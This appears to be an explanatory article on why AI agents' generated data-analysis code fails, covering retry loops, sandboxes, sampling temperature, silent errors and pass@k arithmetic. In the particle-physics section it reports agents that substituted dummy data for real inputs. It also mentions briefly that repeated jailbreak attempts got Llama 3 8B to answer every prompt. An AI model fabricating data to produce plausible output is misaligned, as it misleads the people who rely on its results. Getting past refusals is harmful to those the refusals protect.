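# Reliability of AI-Written Analysis Code: Execution Failures, Retries and Error Feedback

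## How an AI agent writes, runs and retries analysis code

An AI data-analysis agent takes a question in ordinary language, writes a program to answer it from a dataset, runs the program and reports the result. A large language model writes the program but cannot run it, because the model only takes in and produces text. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes an agent for public datasets, such as those on data.gov. This agent therefore pairs the model with a separate execution environment that holds the data and runs the model's Python scripts.

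The harness is ordinary software that runs the model's code, returns the output to the model and controls retries. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, a model on its own has no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt. The harness supplies the loop that lets it continue. An analysis pipeline is a sequence of computing steps that turns raw data into a finished result.

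### One request, step by step

Suppose an office keeps a small file called `labour.csv`, with one row per region and all figures in thousands of people:

```
region,unemployed,labour_force,population
North,60,800,2000
South,60,1000,1500
```

A user asks for the unemployment rate in each region. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives, from the request, the file's name and an output contract. The output contract specifies the form of the program's output, including field names and units. Here it requires one JSON object (JSON is a plain-text format for structured data) with a percentage for each region, so that the next program in the pipeline can read the answer without human help.

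The harness in this example does not show the model the column names, so the model has to guess them. It writes:

```python
import json
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("labour.csv")
df["rate"] = 100 * df["unemployed"] / df["labor_force"]
print(json.dumps(dict(zip(df["region"], df["rate"].round(1)))))
```

`pandas` is the usual Python library for working with tables. The program is sensible except for one word, which has the British spelling in the file, `labour_force`.

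The harness runs this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad program can do little damage, because nobody has read the code. In the *Code execution tool* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the sandbox is a Linux container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory, no internet access and a fixed set of installed libraries, including `pandas`. After each command, the tool returns the printed output, any error messages, and a return code, which is 0 for success and nonzero for failure.

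This program prints nothing, and its return code is not 0. The error messages contain a traceback, Python's record of where a program was when it crashed. With the lines from inside `pandas` left out, it looks like this:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "analysis.py", line 5, in <module>
    df["rate"] = 100 * df["unemployed"] / df["labor_force"]
KeyError: 'labor_force'
```

The last line gives the type of error, or exception. A `KeyError` means the program looked up a name that does not exist, in this case `labor_force`. The lines above it show that the lookup is on line 5.

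Now the harness has a decision to make. The run failed and the harness has attempts left, so it builds a new prompt from the original request, the failed program and the traceback, and asks for a corrected version. The traceback does not contain the right column name. The model has to infer it, perhaps from the spelling of the file name. If it does, the repair takes one letter:

```python
import json
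import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("labour.csv")
df["rate"] = 100 * df["unemployed"] / df["labour_force"]
print(json.dumps(dict(zip(df["region"], df["rate"].round(1)))))
```

This version prints `{"North": 7.5, "South": 6.0}` with return code 0. The output fits the contract, and the harness accepts it.

Working systems add more checks to the same loop. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from the databases of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. A static checker, which inspects code without running it, first rejected programs with forbidden imports or dangerous constructs. Each program that passed ran in a separate process with a 45-second limit and network access only to Eurostat. It then had to print a single JSON object with six named fields. In the versions of the experiment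 that allowed retries, a failure at any of these steps used up one of three attempts.

### Where harnesses differ

The crash in the example would probably not have happened if the harness had included the first line of the file in the prompt. Harnesses vary widely in how much information about the data they give the model. Necula added a metadata card with the relevant dataset's codes, dimensions and units in three of four experimental conditions. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline for measuring Higgs boson decays. The pipeline first writes a text summary of the data files' internal structure for the model to use.

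Whether a program runs can also depend on the sandbox. A program that needs an extra library may run on a laptop, where it can download the library, but fail in a container without internet access. Memory and lifetime also differ between services. Containers in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* have 1 GB of memory by default and up to 64 GB on request. OpenAI discards their contents after 20 minutes without use, so a later retry requires uploading the files again.

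Whoever builds the harness must also decide what counts as a failure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent for arithmetic problems whose harness retries when the program crashes, runs for more than ten seconds, or prints something other than a number. This rule suits arithmetic but would reject the correct unemployment table above. When the harness runs out of retries, it forwards the model's raw reply, so the next component can receive an answer that no successful run supports.

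### Blind and informed retries

The retry in the unemployment example was an informed retry: the new prompt included information about the failure. Engineers call that information diagnostics. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, writes the procedure as a formula. If $p$ is the problem, $c_{i-1}$ the previous program and $e_{i-1}$ its error message, the model $M$ produces the next program as

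$$c_i = M(p, c_{i-1}, e_{i-1}).$$

The loop ends when a program passes or when it reaches the retry budget, the maximum number of attempts.

In a blind retry, the harness resends the original request without mentioning the failure, so the formula simplifies to $c_i = M(p)$. This comparison is needed to find out whether diagnostics help, because an informed retry gives the model both the error message and another attempt.

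*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compares four kinds of retry prompt. The first contained only the original request. The second added the failed program and a notice saying only that it was incorrect. The third contained the failed program and the test output, which gave the failing input, the expected value and the observed value. The fourth added to the third an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the code.

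| Study | What triggers a retry | What the next prompt contains | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necula, informed condition | Static rejection, crash, timeout or malformed output | Request, metadata card and cleaned-up diagnostics | 3 in all |
| Necula, blind condition | The same | Request and metadata card, unchanged | 3 in all |
| Arimbur | Crash, timeout or failed test | Problem, latest program and error message | 5 in all |
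| Verma | Failed test | One of the four versions described above | First try and 8 retries |
| Gendreau-Distler and colleagues | Execution error | Instruction, program and error message, sent to a supervising model that instructs the coding model | First try and 3 corrections (5 in the largest experiment) |

### Sampling and temperature

A blind retry can succeed only if the same prompt can produce different programs, which depends on how the model selects each token.

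A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. This drawing is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the high scores. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of that token is

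$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that when the example program needs the column name, the American spelling scores one point higher than the British one and every other token scores far lower. At temperature 1 the model writes the American spelling about 73% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 about 88%. The share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. At 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

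At temperature 0, a blind retry of the unemployment request produces the American spelling again and crashes again on line 5. While preparing the experiment, Verma found that the model returned a byte-for-byte identical program on every retry under greedy decoding. Verma therefore set the temperature to 0.8 for all retries and kept greedy decoding for the first attempt only. Arimbur used temperature 0 throughout and still obtained new programs because the retries were informed. Adding the failed program and its error message to the prompt changes the token scores, so a different token can score highest.

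Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output from a model on a shared server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 distinct texts. The server groups requests into batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can shift scores slightly and change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks. When the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were the same. This variation is a weak basis for blind retries, though, because the 80 texts shared their first 102 tokens, and a short program with a wrong column name could easily come back unchanged.

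Some developers can no longer choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* model page, any request that sets it returns an error. Necula used that model and did not change the sampling settings, so the blind retries in that experiment relied on the service's default variation.

### Visible failures, silent errors and correct results

A run of a generated program can end in a visible failure, a silent error or a correct result.

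The misspelled column caused a visible failure, meaning one that the harness can detect without knowing the right answer. Crashes, timeouts, rejections by a static checker and output that breaks the contract are all visible failures. *NS-Copilot* (2026), a paper on an agent for neuroscience data, reports 25 of them in 325 attempts to run code. Most came from wrong variable references or mismatched labels, and the rest from imports that the sandbox forbids. The count excludes scripts that ran past a 300-second limit. The other 92.3% of attempts achieved execution success, meaning that the program finished and produced usable output, though that output could still be wrong.

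For a silent error, suppose the model had repaired the unemployment program with a different column:

```python
df["rate"] = 100 * df["unemployed"] / df["population"]
```

This code also runs and prints `{"North": 3.0, "South": 4.0}`, a valid JSON object with plausible percentages. But an unemployment rate is a share of the labour force, the people who have work or are looking for it, not of the whole population. Both figures are wrong, and so is the ranking, since unemployment is actually higher in the North. The harness still accepts the output because the return code is 0.

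Such errors are common. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which an existing agent, DS-STAR, scored zero on data-analysis tasks. In 405 of them, the agent had delivered a wrong result that looked normal. In one of their examples, the agent was asked to put two top-five rankings side by side. Its program joined the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so it paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

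In Necula's results, code that ran successfully often gave a wrong answer. In the simplest condition, with one attempt and no metadata card, 19 of the model's 90 runs failed visibly. The other 71 ran and printed valid output, but only 25 of them were correct, which leaves 46 silent errors. An answer counted as correct only if it came from the right dataset with the right filters and had the right shape, values and unit. Counting only visible failures would have given a success rate of 79%, but the true rate was 28%.

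The loop reacts only to visible failures. A silent error does not trigger a retry, however many attempts remain in the budget.

### Why analysis is harder to check than ordinary software

Software developers' standard defence against silent errors is to write tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the output with known answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls software generally straightforward to evaluate because one can check whether the code runs and whether the tests pass. In Arimbur's experiments, every problem came with tests. When a program ran without crashing but returned a wrong value, the test raised an `AssertionError`, so the harness could detect the error and retry.

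A data analysis rarely comes with such a test, because people commission an analysis when they do not have the answer. Researchers who study these agents therefore solve the tasks beforehand. Necula computed the right answers from saved copies of the Eurostat data, and Gendreau-Distler and colleagues compared each output with a reference solution. This works for measuring an agent, but an office that wants a new figure every morning would have to do the work twice.

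The model can write its own tests. One workflow in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* has it write a solution together with a block of assertions. These tests can catch slips in the code, but they help much less with a misunderstanding, because the same model writes both the solution and the tests. A model that wrongly uses population as the denominator might assert that every rate lies between 0 and 100, and the rates 3.0 and 4.0 would pass. If it wrote a stricter test that recomputed the rates, it would probably divide by population again.

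Some other kinds of agent produce results that can be checked against an existing record. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports a successful booking, and the evaluator can check the airline's database for the reservation. No such record exists for an unemployment rate that nobody has yet calculated. A person who read the program might well notice the word `population` on line 5, but an unattended pipeline passes the figure to the next step before anyone has looked.

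## Why generated analysis programs fail to run

A model writes an analysis program without information about the disk, the installed libraries or the memory limit, and with at most a few rows of the data unless the harness supplies more. It fills these gaps with whatever was common in its training text. The column name `labor_force` was one such guess, and similar guesses cause most of the crashes below.

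Python raises a `NameError` for an undefined variable only when it reaches the faulty line, perhaps after four minutes of loading data, whereas a Java or Rust compiler rejects the program before it starts. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) leaves Python out of its error count because of this difference. It covers 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models in four compiled languages. Of these, 52,669 never compiled. Undeclared variables and missing imports were common even in code from larger commercial models such as GPT-4.1-mini. A Python harness can catch some of these errors early by first running a linter, a tool that checks for undefined names and similar mistakes without executing the code.

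### Wrong assumptions about the data

If next year's `labour.csv` marks one missing count with a colon, as Eurostat's tables do, `pandas` will read the whole `unemployed` column as text, and the program will stop at the division on line 5 with a `TypeError`.

In *AssistedDS*, Luo, Xian and colleagues (2025) recorded many crashes of this kind. They gave three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) the data from five contests on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions, and asked for a complete program in one reply. The prompt included a description of the data, a preview of it and notebooks by other contestants. In the contest on Rossmann's store sales, 100 failures, or 38%, came from averaging a column that contained text. In another contest, programs tried to fill the gaps in a column of letter codes with the column's mean. These crashes happened even though the preview showed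 the models what the columns looked like.

Dates cause failures in much the same way. One program was written for timestamps like `2012-01-01 00:00:00` and stopped with a `ValueError` when it read `1/1/2012 0:00`. A wrong guess about the date format may also go unnoticed. By default, `pandas` reads `01/02/2026` as 2 January. If the correct date is 1 February and every row falls on the first of a month, the program runs to the end without an error, although a single row dated `13/02/2026` would have crashed it.

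Prediction programs, which fit a statistical model to a training table and then apply it to a test table, also assume that the two tables have the same form. In Kaggle's bike-sharing contest, Luo and colleagues traced 107 failures (47.5% of the total) to programs that dropped the columns `casual` and `registered` from the training table, as the notebooks had advised, but left them in the test table. The library then raised an error because the test table had columns that were absent when the model was fitted. Another 58 failures came from unknown categories. Many of these programs treated the year as a label, took their list of labels from a training table that covered only 2011, and crashed on `2012`. A program avoids both faults if it prepares the two tables with one shared function and treats time as a number.

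Some data-loading mistakes don't stop a program from running. *OGDA* (2026), a paper on an agent that analyses large mixed collections of files, lists mishandled headers, skipped rows, unit conversions and duplicates among the causes of failure, but classes them as substantive errors rather than execution failures.

The usual remedy is a data schema, a short description of each table that the harness computes from the file and puts in the prompt. Wang, Danek and Sun (2025), in *BIODSA-1K*, needed one because their 1,029 hypotheses from cancer research came with six tables each on average, and a typical table had 879 columns. Their software recorded each column's name, type, number of distinct values and share of missing values, along with its commonest entries or its range. The model never received a patient's record. For a monthly version of the unemployment file, a schema could look like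 this:

```
labour.csv, 24 rows
month         date, DD/MM/YYYY       0% missing   01/01/2025 to 01/12/2025
region        text                   0% missing   North (12), South (12)
unemployed    integer, ":" = missing 4% missing   52 to 63
labour_force  integer                0% missing   800 to 1010
```

These five lines specify the spelling, the date order and the colon. The harness should regenerate them on every run, since a description typed by hand goes out of date when the file changes. Mistakes are still possible with a schema. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the most common group of crashes came from misusing variables and objects, which includes looking up names that do not exist.

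### Lost files and paths

Many pipelines pass data from one step to the next through files. For example, a cleaning step writes `clean.csv`, but the next step, whose program the model writes in a separate call, tries to open `data/cleaned.csv` and stops with a `FileNotFoundError`. Each program is correct on its own, but the file paths don't match. The same error appears when a program uses a relative path, such as `output/table.csv`, and the harness starts it from a different folder, or when the sandbox expires between steps and its files are lost.

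The solution is to have the harness name the files instead of the model. The harness can choose a full path for every input and output, pass these paths to the program, and check after each step that the output file exists and is not empty. Workflow managers already do much of this. For example, Snakemake, which runs the Higgs boson pipeline of Gendreau-Distler and colleagues, uses a rule for each step that lists the step's input and output files.

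*OGDA* includes cases in which the collection lacked a required file and the agent used a substitute. Instead of failing visibly, the program may then produce a wrong result without raising an error.

### Missing, renamed and invented packages

An import statement fails with a `ModuleNotFoundError` if the sandbox lacks the package. Where the sandbox allows downloads, installing the package can still be a problem because its name may differ from the one in the import statement. For example, the package that provides `cv2` is called `opencv-python`. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a checker for package names in generated code, and such mismatches caused most of its mistakes until they added a table of 24 known pairs of import and package names.

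A harness that installs whatever name the code imports may install the wrong package, even when the download succeeds. Raj and Sahu's checker flagged suspect names 179 times, and half of those flags were for names that existed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Several of these names were lookalikes of well-known projects, such as `pil` for Pillow.

Libraries also change after the model has learned them. `pandas` removed the `append` method of its tables in version 2.0, so code in the older style now raises an `AttributeError`. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, studied libraries where this happens often: LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, which developers use to build AI agents. Two annotators compared 100 generated files with the current documentation and found at least one import error in 84 of them.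 The 228 errors fell into five groups:

| Import error | Errors | Files affected |
|---|---|---|
| Right name, wrong location in the library | 93 | 81 |
| No import for something the code uses | 79 | 54 |
| Invented library, module or class | 28 | 25 |
| Outdated interface | 17 | 17 |
| Import that the code never uses | 11 | 9 |

In another example, GPT-5.2 wrote a program to answer questions about a PDF. Three of its import lines failed because LangChain had moved the components they referred to, for instance from `langchain.document_loaders` to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

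The figure of 84 in 100 does not apply to ordinary data analysis, because Majdoub and colleagues chose these libraries for how fast they change. An unused import also does not crash a program. They judged each file against the current version of the library, so some of the faulty imports would have worked with an older version.

Invented names are a rarer problem. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave nearly 40,000 programming requests to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the package names in their answers against the live public registries. The share of package mentions that referred to nonexistent packages ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini), and it was higher for Python than for JavaScript in every model. All five models had 104 invented names in common.

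An invented package name can do more harm than crashing the program, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone's harness to install it. Churilov found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once hosted malware. Routine analysis seldom leads a model to use suspect packages, though. Raj and Sahu gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 20 ordinary data-engineering requests with one retry each, and none of the final code contained a suspect package. On one group of 30 adversarial requests, the final code contained a suspect package 73% of the time.

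A pinned environment prevents most of these failures. The builder of the harness fixes the exact version of every library in a text file, and an installer reads the file when it creates the sandbox:

```
numpy==2.1.3
pandas==2.2.3
scikit-learn==1.5.2
```

The harness then blocks further installation and includes the same list in the prompt to show which libraries the program can import. A program that runs today will also have the same library versions next month. Pinning does not help if the model was trained on a different version from the one in the list. The builder can pin an older version that the training data covers well, but will miss later fixes, or can supply documentation for the version in use. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that retrieves current documentation, generates code from it and then checks the imports. On 300 tasks with five models, it cut library errors by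 38% to 55% compared with a plain prompt. Tests with individual components removed showed that both the documentation and the checks contributed to the reduction.

### Wrong function calls

Generated code can pass the wrong arguments to a function that exists. The final stage of the Higgs boson pipeline depends on functions that the physicists wrote. One of them, `place_boundary`, finds the best point at which to split the events into one more group. It takes five arguments in a fixed order and returns two values. No model has seen it in training, so a model has to rely on the few lines of description in the prompt to call it correctly. That description gives a value for `num_bins` but none for `min_events`, and in a log that Gendreau-Distler and colleagues published, the supervising model proposed 10 as a default.

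Well-known functions also fail when the data have the wrong shape. Luo and colleagues traced 46 failures in one Kaggle contest to programs that passed a three-dimensional array to a function that accepts at most two dimensions.

Generated programs are more likely to run when the prompt includes a full function signature with types and units, a value for every argument the model cannot infer, and one working example call. A trial run on ten rows exposes most remaining mistakes within seconds.

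### Time and memory limits

A timeout can mean that the program is stuck or that the limit is too short. *NS-Copilot* describes a case where the limit was too short. The agent gave every script 300 seconds, and a script that ran longer scored zero. One of the brain-signal models it used, BrainOmni, needs more computation than the others, and its average score on an Alzheimer's classification task was 20.8 out of 100, the worst of seven configurations. The researchers then repeated its eight runs with more time. All of them finished, in 318 to 680 seconds, and the average rose to 62.3, the best of the seven.

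By contrast, when *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for data agents, raised the overall limits on steps and running time, the agents mostly spent longer in unproductive loops. A longer timeout for single steps could even lead them into worse reasoning. To tell whether a limit is too short or the agent is stuck, a builder can time a program known to be correct on the full data. If that program needs 400 seconds, a 300-second limit will make correct programs fail.

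Memory failures are harder to diagnose because they often leave no traceback: the operating system immediately kills a program that exceeds its memory limit. A common cause is a faulty join, like the one that paired every entry of two top-five rankings. With 100,000 rows on each side, such a join produces 10 billion rows. A single column of numbers then takes 80 gigabytes, while Anthropic's standard container has 5 GiB of memory. A trial on a few rows would not reveal this problem, so the harness also needs to compare row counts before and after a join.

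### Rejection by the harness's own rules

Some programs fail even though their code would normally be correct. For instance, forbidden imports caused 32% of the 25 code failures in *NS-Copilot*.

Programs that ask for user input also often fail. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026), three small commercial models wrote 450 scripts for construction-safety calculations, and about 85% of them ran. Some scripts broke the requirement to work without interaction. A call to Python's `input()` waits for someone to type, so in an unattended sandbox it either raises an `EOFError` or hangs until the time limit.

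The simplest way to prevent these failures is to include the harness's rules in the prompt, since the model otherwise has no access to them. These rules cover the permitted imports, the time limit, and the bans on keyboard input and network access. If the harness checks code before running it, the rejection message should also name the rule that the code broke.

### Malformed output

A program can do all its work correctly and fail in the last line. If the unemployment program also reported a total, it might end with:

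```python
print(json.dumps({"total": df["unemployed"].sum()}))
```

The sum is a NumPy integer, which Python's JSON writer cannot convert, so the program stops with a `TypeError`. If the count for the North is missing, the program still finishes with return code 0, but it prints `{"North": NaN, "South": 6.0}`. `NaN` is not valid JSON, so a strict reader in the next step rejects the whole answer. Progress messages and warnings printed before the JSON have the same effect.

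Some runs also end without producing a final result. *NS-Copilot* compares its agent with an older one, LAMBDA, which scored zero on all eight trials of a Parkinson's task because its sessions ended in LAMBDA's repair loop before it had printed any final figures. A harness can lower this risk by supplying a tested function that converts, checks and writes the result, so the model only has to call it.

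### 657 trials in particle physics

Gendreau-Distler and colleagues counted how often several of these causes ended a run. They divided the Higgs boson analysis into three stages. In data preparation, the program reads files in ROOT, a particle physics format whose columns physicists call branches, and turns them into cleaned arrays. In signal–background separation, it calls a supplied function that trains a classifier to tell Higgs events from others. In categorisation, it groups the events by classifier score, adding boundaries between groups until a new boundary improves the statistical significance by less than 5%.

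Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each stage 219 times, with up to five corrections per attempt. The team evaluated the stages separately, so a failure in one did not affect the next. An output passed only if it matched a reference solution exactly. The success rates were 58% for data preparation, 88% for separation and 74% for categorisation, each with an uncertainty of two or three percentage points. The table gives the causes of the 175 failures. The paper does not divide these causes into crashes and silent errors, so the division in the last column is an interpretation of the category names.

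| Cause of failure | Data preparation | Separation | Categorisation | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data weights zero | 41 | 0 | 0 | Silent error |
| Dummy data created | 15 | 4 | 4 | Silent error |
| Semantic error | 6 | 5 | 17 | Silent error |
| Intermediate file not found | 17 | 13 | 6 | Crash |
| Incorrect branch name | 9 | 0 | 0 | Crash |
| Function-calling error | 1 | 3 | 26 | Crash |
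| Other | 4 | 0 | 4 | Unclear |
| Total | 93 | 25 | 57 | |

On this reading, 92 failures were silent errors and 75 were crashes. The largest single cause, with 41 silent errors, was zero weights. An event's weight sets how much it counts in the analysis. The program probably creates the weight column, does not find the right branch and leaves the initial zeros in place. The array has the right shape and the program ends normally, but every weighted sum is zero. One line that stops the program when all weights are zero would have turned these errors into crashes that the harness could detect.

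Dummy data are made-up values that a program uses in place of real ones. In the paper, a semantic error is code that runs but does not do what the instruction meant.

The causes of failure vary by task. Data preparation programs failed mostly because the model had too little information about the contents of the files. Categorisation programs, which must call supplied functions in a loop, failed mostly because of incorrect function calls and misinterpreted instructions.

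The table counts only failures that remained after the corrections. It leaves out crashes that the model repaired, so first attempts probably crashed far more often than the table shows. Requiring an exact match also marks some defensible answers as wrong. In the published log, which comes from a later test with a Claude Sonnet model, the program exited with code 0 and the supervising model approved the result, but validation failed it for producing five boundaries where the reference had four. The reference program had recorded the significance before placing any boundary, and the generated program had not. The prompt asked only for the "significance after adding each boundary", so a human programmer could have made the same choice.

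After these trials, the team split data preparation into three smaller tasks and stated the location of every input file. They then tested 20 models, running about ten trials per step for most of them. Nine models completed every step at least once. To improve results further, they suggest giving the model lists of packages, the file hierarchy and metadata, which amount to the pinned environment and the data schema.

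### Why the failure rates cannot be ranked

The studies above report failure rates from under 8% to 84%. Each one counted something different:

| Study | Models | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendreau-Distler and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Output differs from the reference after up to five corrections | 93, 25 and 57 of 219 trials |
| Majdoub and colleagues | Several, including Mistral and DeepSeek | A file has at least one import error, by inspection | 84 of 100 files |
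| *NS-Copilot* | GPT-5.2 | An attempt crashes or breaks an import rule; timeouts excluded | 25 of 325 attempts |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o and o3-mini | A block of code raises an error | 13% to 42% of blocks |
| Uddin | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | A script does not run | About 15% of 450 scripts |

Reported rates depend as much on the unit counted as on the definition used. *NS-Copilot* counts attempts, so a script that crashes twice and then runs adds three attempts, two of them failures. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues would count the same script as one success if its output was right. Wang and colleagues count every block of code an agent writes, which favours agents that work in small steps, because a block that only prints the column names hardly ever crashes. Their stepwise agents scored 85% to 87%, against 58% to 77% for agents that wrote the whole program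 at once, but some of that gap may come from easy blocks.

Other definitions of failure do not count crashes. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents build company valuations in a spreadsheet, with at most 50 tool turns and 30 minutes per task. They count a task as incomplete only when the agent delivers no valid workbook, so a script that crashes and is then repaired does not count as a failure. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a "runtime error" means a failed call to the model's service or a request that takes over 600 seconds.

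The percentages from Luo and colleagues are shares of failures, so they don't show how many programs failed. Feature mismatches, for example, made up 47.5% of the failures in the bike-sharing contest. If a better prompt removed all of those mismatches, the share of every other cause would nearly double, even if the number of failures from each stayed the same.

### Which causes have become rarer

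Execution errors, meaning crashes, timeouts and dependency problems, make up a small part of the failures of models released in 2026. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) tests whether agents can find the right files in a large collection and analyse them, and it includes a manual classification of 200 failed runs. Execution errors accounted for 12.6% of failures for Kimi K2.6, a mid-ranking model on this test, and a smaller share for GPT-5.5, one of the strongest, which also failed less often overall. Faulty analysis logic caused 44% of GPT-5.5's failures, and not finding the relevant data caused another 33%.

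At least one open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, now invents packages less often than such models did on average in 2024. Open-weight models then invented an average of 21.7% of the packages they mentioned, according to the earlier study that Churilov repeated with the same prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test, invented 4.8%. Commercial models have changed little. They averaged 5.2% in 2024, and the best one then did as well as the best one now. Even part of this small difference may come from stricter checking, because Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after he switched from old package lists to the live registries.

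Changed library interfaces still cause errors in code written by recent models, as the GPT-5.2 example shows. Better training can only partly fix this, because libraries keep changing after training ends. Recent models also still fail to inspect the data sufficiently. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which tests agents on business spreadsheets, sorted a sample of failures by Claude Opus 4.6 into six groups. Two of the groups were malformed output and exceeded turn limits, but the dominant causes were looking at too little of the spreadsheet and changing the wrong cells.

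In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, the agents usually chose the right data but then planned or implemented the computation badly. Such mistakes seldom stop a program. For example, one program searched book descriptions for a four-digit publication year and matched part of the ISBN instead.

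## The arithmetic of repeated attempts

After a crash, a harness with attempts left can ask the model for another program. The gain depends on how likely each new attempt is to succeed. Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$ and no attempt affects another. One attempt then fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

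$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.61$, the chance of at least one success is 85% in two attempts and 99% in five. Real gains from retrying are much smaller, because tasks seldom all have a 61% chance of success even when the average is 61%.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

Suppose the model succeeds with probability 0.95 on 60% of the tasks and with probability 0.10 on the other 40%. Its average success rate on one attempt is still 61%. After five attempts, it has solved nearly all the easy tasks but only 41% of the hard ones, since $1-0.9^5 = 0.41$. Overall, it has solved 76% of the tasks.

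| Attempts | Simple formula with p = 0.61 | 60% easy tasks, 40% hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 85% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 76% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

The two columns begin to differ at the second attempt. Hard tasks make up 92% of the tasks that fail the first attempt, so a second attempt succeeds on only about 17% of the tasks that failed. Later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, and it takes 36 attempts for the overall success rate to pass 99%.

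The simple formula underestimates the probability of failure unless all tasks are equally hard, in which case it is exact. Plotted against $p$, the failure probability $(1-p)^k$ curves upwards, so its average over unequal tasks is higher than its value at the average $p$.

Real differences in difficulty can be far larger than in this example. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. The paper prints three of the problems, which Codex solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Five attempts would solve the first almost every time, the second 61% of the time and the third 2.5% of the time.

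Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. One of their tests was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub, where each attempt was a complete agent session that started afresh. Arimbur also drew five independent programs for each HumanEval problem, in addition to the informed retries. In every case the measured gain was far below the simple formula's prediction:

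| Study and model | One attempt | Attempts | Simple formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Codex | 28.8% | 100 | 100% | 70.2% |
| Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 5 | 57.9% | 29.6% |
| Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 250 | 100% | 56% |
| Arimbur, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 5 | 99.6% | 79.9% |

The last row is a rough comparison, because Arimbur made the single attempt at temperature 0 and the five attempts at 0.8. None of these experiments involved data analysis, and newer models would score higher, but the same arithmetic applies wherever some tasks are much harder than others.

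Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how fast the failure rate falls with the number of attempts, $k$. It fell exponentially on each problem, as the simple formula predicts, but the average over all problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of $k$. They traced the difference to a small share of problems with a tiny chance of success per attempt.

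In an idealised case where tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts is $1/(k+1)$. That is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. If every task instead had a success probability of 0.5, the failure rate would fall below 1% after seven attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also report an exception. In tests of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, Llama 3 8B answered every prompt within the allowed attempts. With no very hard prompts to keep the average failure rate up, the rate fell faster than any power of $k$. Extra attempts are therefore most useful when failures are mostly random. A program that needs a package missing from the sandbox will fail every time, so blind retries help only if the model happens to write a program without that package.

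### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Researchers call the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds pass@k. (The similar-looking pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed.) The direct way to measure it is to make $k$ attempts at each task and count the tasks with a success, but the result varies a lot from one run of the experiment to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made $n = 200$ attempts per task and calculated pass@k for values of $k$ up to 100. If $m$ of the $n$ attempts at a task succeed, their estimate for that task is

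$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only failures. The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt failed. Any particular group fails completely with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the fraction averages $(1-p)^k$ over repeated experiments. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average.

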